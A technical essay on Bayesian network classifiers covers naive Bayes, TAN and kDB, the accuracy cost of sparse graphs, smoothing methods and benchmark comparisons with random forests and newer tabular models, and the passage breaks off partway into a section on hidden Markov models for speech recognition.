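A stairwell lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, a pattern called exclusive-or. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A naive Bayes classifier is used to predict from the switches whether the lamp is on. Each switch is up half the time when the lamp is on and half the time when it is off, so neither switch on its own changes the odds. The classifier therefore always gives a probability of 0.5 and is right 50% of the time, however many records it learns from.

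One arrow from the upstairs switch to the downstairs switch solves the problem. The downstairs switch now has two parents, the lamp and the upstairs switch:

| Lamp | Upstairs switch | Probability that the downstairs switch is up |
|---|---|---|
| on | up | 0 |
| on | down | 1 |
| off | up | 1 |
| off | down | 0 |

If the upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is down, only "on" is possible. Each of the other three combinations also allows only one answer, so the classifier is always right. This graph is a small example of TAN (tree-augmented naive Bayes), a classifier that lets each input depend on one other input as well as on the class.

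TAN in turn fails on a lamp with three switches that is on when an odd number of them are up. Any two switches are still independent given the lamp's state, so linking them adds nothing. One switch has to depend on both of the others. A more general classifier called kDB allows this by letting each input have up to k other inputs as parents. Each additional switch requires one more parent and doubles the size of the largest table.

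A missing link can also make a classifier overconfident. Suppose a medical test is positive in 75% of people who have a disease and 25% of people who do not. A positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by 3, its likelihood ratio. If the odds were even, they become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Now suppose the database lists the same result in two columns. Naive Bayes treats the columns as independent evidence and multiplies by 3 twice, which gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

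| Columns with the same result | Probability after a positive result | Zero-one loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.25 | 0.655 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.25 | 0.860 |

The share of wrong answers stays the same because the probability stays on the same side of 0.5. Log loss rises, and with three columns it is worse than the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives 0.5. The share of wrong answers can also rise if there is other evidence against disease. If an independent finding divides the odds by 4, the correct probability of disease is 0.43, but the classifier that counts the test twice gives 0.69 and so predicts disease. An arrow between the two columns fixes this, because the second column is certain once the first is known and no longer shifts the odds.

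### Tables that outgrow the data

More links would fix both examples, but they require larger tables. With 1,000 records, a variable with three yes-or-no parents averages 125 records per row of its table, and a variable with ten averages about one. The records are also spread unevenly across the rows. In the pump network, a fault and a leak occur together 1% of the time, so 1,000 records contain about ten examples for that row. Smoothing methods reduce the errors from sparse rows, but they cannot supply the missing information.

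A standard approximation puts a number on this. Estimating d probabilities from N records adds about d/(2N) to the expected log loss. Suppose that a variable really does depend on one more parent, and that leaving out this link costs 0.01 in log loss. Adding it doubles the table, and the extra rows have a cost of their own:

| Parents already in the graph | Extra rows | Added loss with 1,000 records | Added loss with 10,000 records |
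|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.128 | 0.0128 |

With 1,000 records, the link is worth adding to a variable with three parents but not to one with five. With 10,000 records, it is worth adding to a variable with five parents but not to one with eight. (The approximation is rough when rows have only a few records each.) A sparse graph can therefore predict better than a dense one even if the dense one is closer to the truth.

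Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) describe this balance in general terms in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable and that the learning algorithm must choose among those. The chosen model's error then has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any permitted model can reach. For naive Bayes on the two-switch lamp this is 25%, because probabilities chosen by hand could make the classifier answer "on" whenever at least one switch is up, which is wrong only when both are. Setting the probabilities by counting leads to 50% error. Estimation error is the chosen model's additional error over the best permitted model, due to limited data.

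Restricting the choice to interpretable models can raise approximation error but never lower it, because all of those models were already available without the restriction. But it can lower estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck. The restriction reduces accuracy if it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error, and improves accuracy if the reverse is true.

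The sample size largely decides which effect wins. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a simple bound for a finite set of models F and n training records. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the last term is 0.070 for a set of a thousand models and 0.124 for a set of a trillion, so the larger set has to reduce the training error by more than five percentage points to offer a better guarantee. With 100,000 records, a reduction of about half a point is enough. These are worst-case guarantees and actual errors are usually smaller, but they show why a restricted model's statistical advantage fades as data accumulate, while its approximation error remains.

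Dziugaite and colleagues add that the advantage can fail even with moderate amounts of data. If C measures the capacity of a set of models and m is the number of records, estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m). When the best model in the set is almost perfect, the error can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/m. Ignoring constants, a set with a capacity of 100 that contains a nearly perfect model would have an estimation error of 0.01 after 10,000 records, while a simpler set with a capacity of 10 but no nearly perfect model would have an error of 0.032.

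Their analysis applies only when the judgement of what is interpretable does not depend on the training data, so it does not cover a modeller who learns a graph and then deletes the arrows that look odd.

### Generative and discriminative training

The harm from a missing link also depends on how the modeller chooses the parameters. Generative training fits the joint distribution of the inputs and the class, which in a Bayesian network usually means counting cases in the data. Discriminative training chooses the parameters that best predict the class from the inputs, without fitting the distribution of the inputs.

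The standard comparison is between naive Bayes and logistic regression, which models the log odds of the class as a weighted sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

Naive Bayes with yes-or-no inputs has the same form as logistic regression, because multiplying the odds by one factor per input amounts to adding one term per input to the log odds. The two methods differ in how they set the weights. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) presents logistic regression as a special case of naive Bayes and concludes that generative and discriminative models are not separate families.

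In the example with the duplicated test, logistic regression can give each column half the weight and get the correct 0.75. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison illustrate the same point with redundant inputs. According to the slides, if the inputs are independent given the class, the two methods produce identical classifiers once there is enough data.

But discriminative training can make a network's tables harder to interpret. To give the correct 0.75 without a link between the two columns, a naive Bayes network could set the probability of a positive result to 0.634 for people with the disease and 0.366 for people without it. Each column then multiplies the odds by 1.73, and both together multiply them by 3. A doctor who checked the table against the records would find 75% and 25% instead. The network needs wrong entries to predict correctly, and other pairs of wrong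 entries would work equally well, so the numbers are not unique either.

Generative training has an advantage when data are scarce. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, argued that naive Bayes may need far fewer training records than logistic regression to approach its final error rate, although that rate is usually higher than logistic regression's. Naive Bayes should therefore be more accurate on small training sets, and logistic regression should overtake it as the training set grows.

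Logistic regression needs a number of records proportional to the number of inputs, n, to come close to its final error. Naive Bayes can do so with a number proportional to the logarithm of n, because it estimates each probability separately. By a standard inequality, the chance that one estimate from m records is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²m). Naive Bayes makes 2n such estimates, so with m records in each class, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 4n exp(−2ε²m). To get all of them within 0.05 with 95% confidence, 1,337 records per class are enough for 10 inputs, and 2,258, about 1.7 times as many, are enough for 1,000 inputs.

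Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate classifications, though, because the classifier adds up n terms, and n small errors can add up to a large one. Ng and Jordan therefore also need the total log odds to be rarely close to zero, where a small error would change the answer. This condition holds for large n if a fixed share of the inputs differ between the classes and the inputs are independent given the class, though Ng and Jordan call the independence assumption unrealistic. The condition can also hold if the inputs are weakly dependent, but if they are strongly dependent, the logarithmic rate may not apply. The theorem also assumes that neither class is very rare and that no input is almost certain to be present or absent.

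The experiments agreed with the theory better than these conditions would suggest. Ng and Jordan ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging results over 1,000 random splits into training and test records. Logistic regression was generally less accurate with few training records but caught up as the number grew. In a few cases it didn't catch up, mostly on datasets that may have been too small to reach the crossover.

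The original proof assumes that logistic regression minimises the number of training errors, which is hard to compute. In practice, it minimises log loss. For the two-switch lamp, the best weighted sum, "on if either switch is up", is right 75% of the time, but minimising log loss sets both weights to zero and leaves logistic regression at 50%, no better than naive Bayes. The guarantee that logistic regression eventually does at least as well as naive Bayes applies only to the loss it is trained on. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) redid the analysis for log loss and again found that logistic regression needs a number of records proportional to n, compared with log n for naive Bayes, provided the classes differ on a fixed share of the inputs.

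People often shorten the result to a rule of thumb. For example, *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) concludes that naive Bayes should beat logistic regression only when samples are small. Whether a sample is small depends on the number of inputs, since 1,000 records are many for ten inputs but few for ten thousand.

Ng and Jordan say that their analysis extends easily to Bayesian networks with a fixed graph and a limited number of parents per variable. The limit on parents is essential, because naive Bayes learns quickly by leaving out links between inputs. They contrast their result with earlier work by the statistician Bradley Efron, who found a much smaller advantage for generative training. Efron's model allowed every pair of inputs to be correlated, and fitting it takes at least as many records as there are inputs. The extension also assumes that the graph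 is known in advance, so it does not cover networks whose graphs are learned from the same data.

### When many models fit equally well

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no accurate model is interpretable. Several researchers argue that this conflict is less common than people think, because many datasets allow a great number of accurate models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

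Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set as the models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. They argue that if the ratio is large, the set probably contains a simple model.

They illustrate the argument by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 simple models and 0.0053% of all models are good. The chance that none of the simple models is good is (1 − 0.000053)^100,000, or about 0.5%. At least one simple model is therefore very likely to be good, even though good models are rare. This holds only if the simple models are spread like a random sample, an assumption the researchers admit is artificial.

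Another of their theorems replaces the random sample with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If the loss also changes smoothly from one model to the next, a large Rashomon set contains several simple models. The first assumption already contains much of the conclusion. It fails for the two-switch lamp if the simple models are naive Bayes classifiers, because none of them comes close to the right answer.

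The case therefore depends heavily on experiments. Semenova and colleagues ran five kinds of algorithm, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Where the ratio was relatively large, all five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of one another, and the simpler ones also did well on new data. This suggests a quick check. If very different algorithms score about the same, a simple model is worth looking for.

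However, even the "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that level, the random-sample argument gives the same assurance only with about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, so it explains little about these datasets. The margin was also generous, since a model could count as good with five more errors per hundred cases than the best one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for large Rashomon ratios. When outcomes are noisy, complex models overfit, and analysts who test their models on held-out data respond by choosing simpler ones. Good models make up a larger share of these simpler classes, which raises the ratio. In 19 datasets, the ratio fell as the researchers allowed more complex trees or linear models. When they flipped labels at random in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. The researchers acknowledge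 that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments, and they present it as a technical reason to prefer interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

Noisy labels can make models look closer in accuracy than they are. Suppose one model is always right and another is wrong in 8% of cases. If 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, the models appear to be wrong in 20% and 24.8% of cases. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8, which puts the worse model within a five-point margin of the better one.

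How to interpret the smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If the randomness is in the world, as when a patient's recovery depends on chance events, no model can predict it and the smaller gap is real. If clerks entered the wrong outcomes, the worse model still makes 8 more mistakes per hundred patients, but the measured gap is only a little over half that. The researchers expect real datasets to contain both kinds of noise, so similar scores on noisy records do not prove that a simple model loses little accuracy.

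### From a simple model to a usable graph

Even if a simple and accurate model exists, it may not be a graphical model. Semenova and colleagues tested trees and linear models but no Bayesian networks, and Semenova's *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* also concentrates on them. A pattern that is simple for one kind of model can be complicated for another. A decision tree describes the two-switch lamp with three questions, while naive Bayes cannot describe it. Conversely, if the class is the majority vote of fifteen yes-or-no inputs, naive Bayes can reproduce it with 31 numbers, but a decision tree needs at least 12,870 leaves.

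The simple model may also be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve the loan if the applicant has a salary and savings, or a salary and a guarantor, or a house and no debts". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can reliably learn such rules from examples if it has to output them in this form.

The task becomes easy if the algorithm may write the rule in a longer form. Every such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w", with one item taken from each alternative. The algorithm can start with every possible condition and cross out any that an approved applicant fails to meet. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 40 possible items (each input and its opposite) and 40³ = 64,000 conditions to start from. The remaining list can predict well but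 may be far too long to read. A short rule with the same accuracy exists, so the accuracy lost by requiring a short rule comes from limited computing time.

An algorithm can quickly find the tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN) graph that best fits the data, but finding the best-scoring Bayesian network is NP-hard in general once variables may have two parents. A poor result may therefore mean that the search missed a better graph with equally few links.

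The argument from many good models is weakest for raw images and text. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, apply it mainly to tables of data with noisy outcomes, and Rudin and Carlson name computer vision as an area where deep learning leads. People usually agree on what a photograph shows, so there is little noise to narrow the gap in accuracy between good and bad models. The content also depends on the arrangement of many pixels, and moving an object slightly to one side changes many inputs without changing the right answer. This would be hard to represent in a graph with one node per pixel and a few parents for each. Rudin and Carlson still claim that one can nearly always find an accurate and interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. But that model could be a neural network with a more readable design, so their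 claim does not show that a Bayesian network can be as accurate.

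## Accuracy on standard tables of data

Many machine learning researchers regard Bayesian networks as a way to represent knowledge and use other methods when they want accurate predictions. Lerner (2023) disputes this view in *Empowering Interpretable, Explainable Machine Learning Using Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Most of the evidence comes from the UCI archive, a public collection of datasets that researchers have used to compare classifiers since the 1990s. Since then, accuracy has improved mainly through better ways of estimating the probability tables, while the types of graph have hardly changed.

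### How TAN and kDB work

An algorithm that is free to choose any graph does not always produce a more accurate classifier than naive Bayes. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) tested such an algorithm on 25 datasets, 23 of them from the archive. The unrestricted networks were significantly more accurate than naive Bayes on six datasets and significantly less accurate on another six. All the datasets on which they did badly had more than 15 inputs. On two of these, with 35 and 36 inputs, the networks used only five inputs to predict the class.

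The cause was the score that guided the search. It measures how well a network describes all the variables, and the class is only one of them. If 35 yes-or-no inputs behaved like independent fair coins, they would contribute 35 × 0.693 = 24.3 to the log loss for each record. A class with two equally common values would contribute only 0.693, even if the network always gave both values equal probability. An algorithm can therefore improve the score a good deal without predicting the class any better.

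TAN avoids this by linking the class to every input from the start, so the algorithm only has to choose links between inputs. It does so in five steps:

1. For every pair of inputs, calculate how much one reveals about the other once the class is known.
2. Draw a link between every pair and give it this quantity as its weight.
3. Keep the links that connect all the inputs without a loop and have the largest total weight.
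4. Choose any input as the root and point the arrows away from it.
5. Add an arrow from the class to every input.

The quantity in the first step is the conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | C) = Σ p(x, y, c) ln [ p(x, y | c) / (p(x | c) p(y | c)) ]

For the stairwell lamp with two switches, the conditional mutual information between the switches is 0.693, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable, because anyone who knows whether the lamp is on can work out one switch from the other. Without conditioning on the class, the switches would be independent and the algorithm would have no reason to link them. With three switches, the conditional mutual information is zero for every pair. Friedman and colleagues found the same problem when they used a greedy search to add links freely to naive Bayes on data with a similar pattern. No single link improved the score, so the search stopped at once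 and returned naive Bayes.

They proved that the five steps find the TAN graph that best fits the data, in time that grows with the number of records and the square of the number of inputs. In their tests, TAN was more accurate than naive Bayes overall and compared well with C4.5, a leading decision-tree method of the time.

The arrows in a TAN graph give little information about causes. The method makes the class a parent of every input, and the directions of the other arrows depend on an arbitrary choice of root. This is why one published example, learned from diabetes records, has an arrow from diabetes to age.

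kDB, which Sahami proposed in 1996, allows more links. It ranks the inputs by how much each reveals about the class and then works down the list. Each input receives the class as a parent, along with up to k of the inputs above it, namely those that reveal most about it once the class is known. If the ranking is A, B, C, D and k is 2, then B depends on A, C depends on A and B, and D depends on two of the other three. Because the method still assesses candidate parents one at a time, it can miss the three-switch pattern when there are other inputs to choose from.

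The tables grow quickly. With two classes and inputs that take five values each, a full table has 10 rows in kDB-1, 250 in kDB-3 and 6,250 in kDB-5.

### Letting sparse rows borrow from fuller ones

Even in TAN, where each input has at most two parents, some rows have too few records for reliable estimates. Friedman and colleagues therefore combined each row's frequencies with the input's overall frequencies, giving the overall frequencies the weight of five extra records. If a row has two records, both positive, and the input is positive in 30% of all records, the estimate is (2 + 5 × 0.3) / (2 + 5) = 0.5 instead of 1.

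On a dataset of 148 lymphography records, smoothing raised TAN's accuracy from 66.87% to 85.03% without changing the network's structure. Naive Bayes, which has more records for each row of its probability tables, improved only from 79.72% to 81.73%. Without smoothing, TAN's extra links would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

The overall frequency is a crude guide, because some rows of a table resemble one another more than others do. Petitjean, Buntine and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate parameter estimation for Bayesian network classifiers using hierarchical Dirichlet processes*, arrange each table as a tree. It branches first on the class, then on the parent that reveals most about the input, and so on down to the individual rows. A row borrows from the branch just above it, which covers the most similar rows, and that branch borrows from the one above it:

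estimate = (count in the row + α × estimate one level up) / (records in the row + α)

The number α sets how strongly a row borrows. Friedman and colleagues fixed the equivalent number at five, whereas the newer method estimates α from the data by repeated random sampling. The newer method is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities, which it applies at each level of the tree.

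A small example from the paper has a table with one row for each of two classes. The first class has only two records, and the input is present in both.

| Second class: input present in | Raw frequency in first class | Fixed smoothing | Hierarchical smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 records | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 4 of 13 records | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Fixed smoothing here adds one imaginary record, split evenly between the two values, and does not use the second class. The hierarchical estimate is higher when the input is also common in that class.

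Petitjean and colleagues tested hierarchical smoothing on 68 UCI datasets. They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated this five times. They compared it with adding a constant to the counts, tuned for each dataset. On zero-one loss, hierarchical smoothing did better for all eight types of graph they tried. For naive Bayes it did better on 41 datasets and worse on 23, and for kDB-5 it did better on 60 and worse on 4.

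Hierarchical smoothing also reversed the comparison with random forests. On zero-one loss against a forest of 100 trees, TAN with the older smoothing had 26 wins, 3 draws and 39 losses. With hierarchical smoothing it had 42 wins, 3 draws and 23 losses, a statistically significant lead. Part of the lost accuracy that had seemed to come from the sparse graph therefore came from poor estimates in its tables.

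The improvement makes the tables slightly harder to check. If an event occurred in two out of two records, an engineer will see 0.89 in the table instead of 1, and has to understand the borrowing to know why.

### The 2025 comparison with random forests

*Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (Cooper, Webb and Schmidt, 2025) replaces the sampling, which is slow and complicated, with a regression. Each branch of the tree gets a coefficient for each value of the input, and the coefficients along a row's path add up to scores that a standard formula converts into probabilities. In the pump network, the row for a fault with a leak would combine a coefficient for the fault with one for the leak given a fault. The regression penalises large coefficients, so if few records contain both a fault and a leak, the second coefficient stays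 close to zero and the row stays close to the estimate for faults in general.

The method has two versions, a simple one with a fixed penalty and a Bayesian one that estimates the penalty's strength. Across the 42 datasets on which both methods ran, the simple version took about 87 seconds to fill in TAN's tables, compared with 865 for hierarchical Dirichlet smoothing. Predictions were no worse, and with kDB-3 the Bayesian version had a lower log loss than the Dirichlet method on 27 of the 42 datasets, though usually by a small margin.

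The main experiment used 50 UCI datasets and tenfold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Cooper and colleagues divided every numerical input into categories before training. The random forest had 100 trees and used the same categorised data. The table shows wins, draws and losses for the Bayesian network classifiers against the forest.

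| Graph | Smoothing | Zero-one loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAN | Add one to each count | 16-5-29 | 34-0-16 |
| TAN | Hierarchical Dirichlet | 15-5-25 | 31-0-11 |
| TAN | Regression, simple | 20-4-26 | 35-0-15 |
| TAN | Regression, Bayesian | 19-4-27 | 36-0-14 |
| kDB-3 | Add one to each count | 11-4-35 | 31-0-19 |
| kDB-3 | Hierarchical Dirichlet | 10-2-30 | 29-0-13 |
| kDB-3 | Regression, simple | 18-2-30 | 33-0-17 |
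| kDB-3 | Regression, Bayesian | 15-4-31 | 33-0-17 |

(The Dirichlet method ran on only 42 datasets, but its published zero-one record with TAN adds up to 45, so at least one of those three numbers must be wrong.)

All the Bayesian network classifiers had higher zero-one loss than the forest but lower log loss. Cooper and colleagues tested the differences for TAN on the 42 datasets. Every version of TAN ranked above the forest on log loss by a statistically significant margin, but the differences in zero-one loss were not significant.

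They report no such test for kDB-3, but the win-loss records allow a rough sign test. This gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a record at least as uneven, leaving out draws. For the Bayesian regression with TAN, the probability is about 30% on zero-one loss and 0.3% on log loss. With kDB-3, it is about 3% on both. Chance could therefore easily explain the forest's lead in zero-one loss over TAN, but less easily its lead over kDB-3.

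The disagreement with the earlier study is harder to explain. TAN with hierarchical Dirichlet smoothing beat the forest on zero-one loss in the earlier study but lost to it in the later one, even though Cooper and colleagues used the code that Petitjean and colleagues had published. The studies used different collections of datasets and different software for the forest, and one trained on half of each dataset while the other trained on nine tenths. Less training data should favour a model with fewer parameters, but neither study isolates this effect.

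### Why log loss favours the Bayesian networks

A forest can classify well and still have a poor log loss if it sometimes gives the true class a probability of 0. Cooper and colleagues do not explain the gap, but this is a plausible cause because of how a forest calculates probabilities. With the usual settings of the software they used, each tree keeps splitting until a leaf contains only one class or cannot be split further. Many leaves therefore give one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, and the forest reports the average over its trees.

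When all 100 trees give the true class a probability of zero, so does the forest. The log loss for that case is infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. If this number is 10⁻¹⁵, the loss is 34.5. One such case among 1,000 adds 0.035 to the average log loss but only 0.001 to the zero-one loss. Smoothed probability tables never produce an exact zero, so a Bayesian network's worst mistakes add less to its log loss.

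Averaging over 100 trees that often disagree pulls most of an untuned forest's predicted probabilities towards the middle. Under this explanation, the poor result comes mostly from a small number of cases where all the trees agree on the wrong answer.

Two results fit the explanation. TAN beat the forest on log loss by 34 datasets to 16 even with the crudest smoothing, so the new estimation methods cannot be the main reason. Petitjean and colleagues measured probabilities by root mean squared error, which limits the penalty for any one mistake, and on that measure TAN with ordinary smoothing lost to the forest on 43 datasets and won on 25. The two studies differ in too many ways for these results to settle the matter. The forest's probabilities would settle it, but Cooper and colleagues did not publish them.

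A simple correction might remove much of the gap. Adding one imaginary vote for each of two classes would turn 0 votes out of 100 into 1 out of 102 and reduce the loss for a unanimous mistake from 34.5 to 4.6. One could also require more records in each leaf. Petitjean and colleagues considered zero-one loss the fairer test because they did not regard a random forest as a probabilistic model. But the log-loss result matters to anyone who uses a forest without such corrections to estimate risk.

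### What categories and small datasets conceal

Cooper and colleagues categorised the inputs because their networks need categories, and gave the forest the same data to compare the methods on equal terms. In practice, however, a forest doesn't need categorised data because it can learn cut-off points from the data itself.

Both studies used the standard method of sorting numerical inputs into categories, which examines one input at a time and divides its range only where this helps to separate the classes. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two sliding controls is in the upper half of its range. Neither control's position alone helps to predict whether the lamp is on, so the method makes no cut and puts all positions of each control into one category. TAN and the forest would then both have to guess, although a forest given the original positions could learn the pattern. The forest's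 results on datasets with numerical inputs may therefore understate how accurate it can be.

Most of the datasets are also small, which favours models with few parameters. Of the 50, 28 have fewer than 1,000 records and only four have more than 10,000. Petitjean and colleagues observed that the forest caught up with TAN on larger datasets, but TAN still beat the forest on six of their ten largest. Selective kDB, a variant that uses the training data to choose both k and the inputs to keep, beat the forest on seven. The forest is therefore not always more accurate on large tables when all the inputs are categories.

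Counts of wins and losses also omit the size of the differences. A classifier could lose by a tenth of a percentage point on 27 datasets and win by ten points on 19, and its record would still look like a narrow defeat. Cooper and colleagues plotted the individual results and found large wins on both sides. The accuracy lost by choosing a Bayesian network thus varies considerably between datasets, and a user cannot predict the loss on a new dataset from their totals.

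### Neural networks, boosted trees and foundation models

Cooper and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with neural networks or with boosted trees, which are decision trees added one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Few such direct comparisons exist, and most are old.

Petitjean and colleagues compared selective kDB, a Bayesian network, with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on a genetics dataset with 50 million training records. The random forest could not run on it within their 138-gigabyte memory limit. Selective kDB had an error rate of 0.318% and XGBoost 0.314%, but selective kDB had the lower root mean squared error (0.0544 against 0.0594). Here too, the smoothing mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of model. With the older smoothing, the Bayesian network's error rate was 1.499%, worse than the roughly 1% from always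 giving the more common answer. XGBoost ran with the default settings of an early version, so tuning might have improved its results.

Correa, Bielza and Pamies-Teixeira (2009), in *Comparison of Bayesian networks and artificial neural networks for quality detection*, compared how well TAN and a small neural network predicted the smoothness of a milled aluminium surface, in four grades, from seven inputs such as the hardness of the metal and the force on the cutting tool. In tenfold cross-validation on 1,262 records, TAN was right in 96.35% of cases and the neural network in 94.84%. The neural network misclassified 25 pieces that TAN got right, while TAN misclassified six that the neural network got right, a statistically significant difference.

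This result is weak evidence about today's neural networks, since the one in the study had a single hidden layer of 11 units. The test may also have been easy for both models. The records came from 58 planned milling runs, several with identical settings, so randomly dividing the records probably put measurements from the same run in both the training and the test data.

The researchers also praise TAN's graph for showing causal effects between the variables. But the graph makes the smoothness of the finished surface a parent of the metal's hardness, which was fixed before milling began. The one probability table they print gives the probabilities of eight hardness ranges for each combination of smoothness and tool feed. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the probabilities are spread almost evenly, so a reader learns very little from them.

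Meanwhile, the best opaque models have improved. In February 2025, *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) still cited several recent benchmarks in which boosted trees outperformed neural networks on tables of data. A few months later, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, found that the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees when users tuned each model and combined several versions of it. On smaller datasets, the most accurate models were foundation models such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a vast number of artificial tables. It uses the records in a new table to predict the missing outcomes without further training. By May 2026, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a later version, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

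TabArena is a benchmark with a public ranking that its maintainers keep up to date. Its first 16 models included random forests, three kinds of boosted trees, several neural networks, three foundation models and logistic regression, but no Bayesian network. No other comparison of such models from 2025 or 2026 appears to include one either, so the gap in accuracy between Bayesian network classifiers and today's most accurate models on tables of data is unmeasured.

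The existing results cannot fill this gap. TabArena gives a random forest with default settings a fixed rating of 1,000 and rates the other models relative to it. TAN's record against a forest cannot place it on that scale, because the forests and the datasets differ. The forest in TabArena can use numerical inputs as they are. TabArena kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets its curators examined, requiring at least 500 training records and excluding data generated by a fixed rule. Nineteen of the 50 datasets in the 2025 study have fewer than 500 records altogether, and others, such as a complete list of final positions in noughts and crosses, follow a rule exactly.

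The measures differ as well. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers support claims of best performance, lists 30 of TabArena's datasets as binary classification, 8 as multiclass classification and 13 as regression. TabArena's main ranking uses AUC, which ignores calibration, for the binary tasks and log loss only for the multiclass tasks.

Opaque models' scores on some of the older datasets suggest that the gap between them and Bayesian networks would vary by dataset. *Prior-Fitted Networks Scale to Larger Datasets When Treated as Weak Learners* (2025) compares nine methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and versions of TabPFN. On a survey of contraceptive choices that Cooper and colleagues also used, all nine scored between 0.70 and 0.73. On a dataset of vehicle outlines that appears in both of the older Bayesian network studies, the boosted trees scored between 0.92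 and 0.93 and the versions of TabPFN about 0.96. A Bayesian network that matched the boosted trees on the vehicle dataset would still score lower than TabPFN.

Results for other transparent models are only indirect evidence of how accurate Bayesian networks are. Semenova and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex models included no Bayesian networks. TabArena also includes an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a separate effect for each input and for some pairs of inputs, then adds the effects up. A user can inspect each effect on a plot. But this model is trained discriminatively, whereas TAN is trained generatively, so TAN might not come close to the leaders even if the additive model did.

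## Accuracy on speech, text and images

Neural networks have beaten graphical models more clearly on speech, text and images than on tables. A table's columns are already named variables, but a second of telephone speech is 8,000 measurements of air pressure, none of which is informative on its own. Nobody can list the useful variables in advance, so a graphical model of such data needs hidden variables between the raw signal and the answer.

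### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

For decades, speech recognisers relied on the hidden Markov model, a Bayesian network for sequences. It has one hidden state z for each time step, with an arrow to the next state and another to the observation x at that step:

p(x₁, …, x_T, z₁, …, z_T) = ∏ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) p(x_t | z_t)

The first factor is the transition probability and the second is the emission probability. In an invented example, each state is either speech or silence, and each frame (a short slice of the recording) is either loud or quiet. The two states are equally likely at the start, and each continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. A frame is loud with probability 0.8 during speech and 0.1 during silence. A quiet frame on its own is speech with probability 0.18, but a quiet frame between two loud ones is speech with probability 0.80, because the state is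 unlikely to switch to silence and straight back. This exact calculation takes time proportional to the length of the recording and to the square of the number of states.

In a real recogniser, each state stands for part of a speech sound. A sound changes with the sounds before and after it, so engineers give it a separate short chain of states for each such pair and let similar states share parameters. A dictionary links sounds to words, a language model gives the probability of each sequence of words, and the recogniser searches for the most probable sentence.

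The emission probabilities came from Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves. A typical system for telephone calls had 9,304 states, each with 40 bell curves over the 39 numbers that described a frame. Each curve has 39 means, 39 variances and a weight, which makes 9,304 × 40 × 79 = 29.4 million parameters. Each parameter has a definition, such as the average of the twelfth number in one variant of one sound, but nobody could check its value by listening.

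### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu replaced the mixtures with a neural network and kept the hidden Markov model. The neural network takes a frame with its neighbours and estimates the probability of each state. The Markov model instead uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the neural network's estimate divided by the state's overall frequency. If the neural network gives a rare sound and silence the same probability, and silence is 100 times as common, the rare sound gets a score 100 times as high.

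The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On a test set of phone calls, the neural network reduced it from 27.4% to 18.5%. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) breaks this result into steps and adds a second test set. Every system in the table except the one in the last row learned from the same 309 hours of speech.

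| Model of the sounds | Word error rate, first test set | Word error rate, second test set |
|---|---|---|
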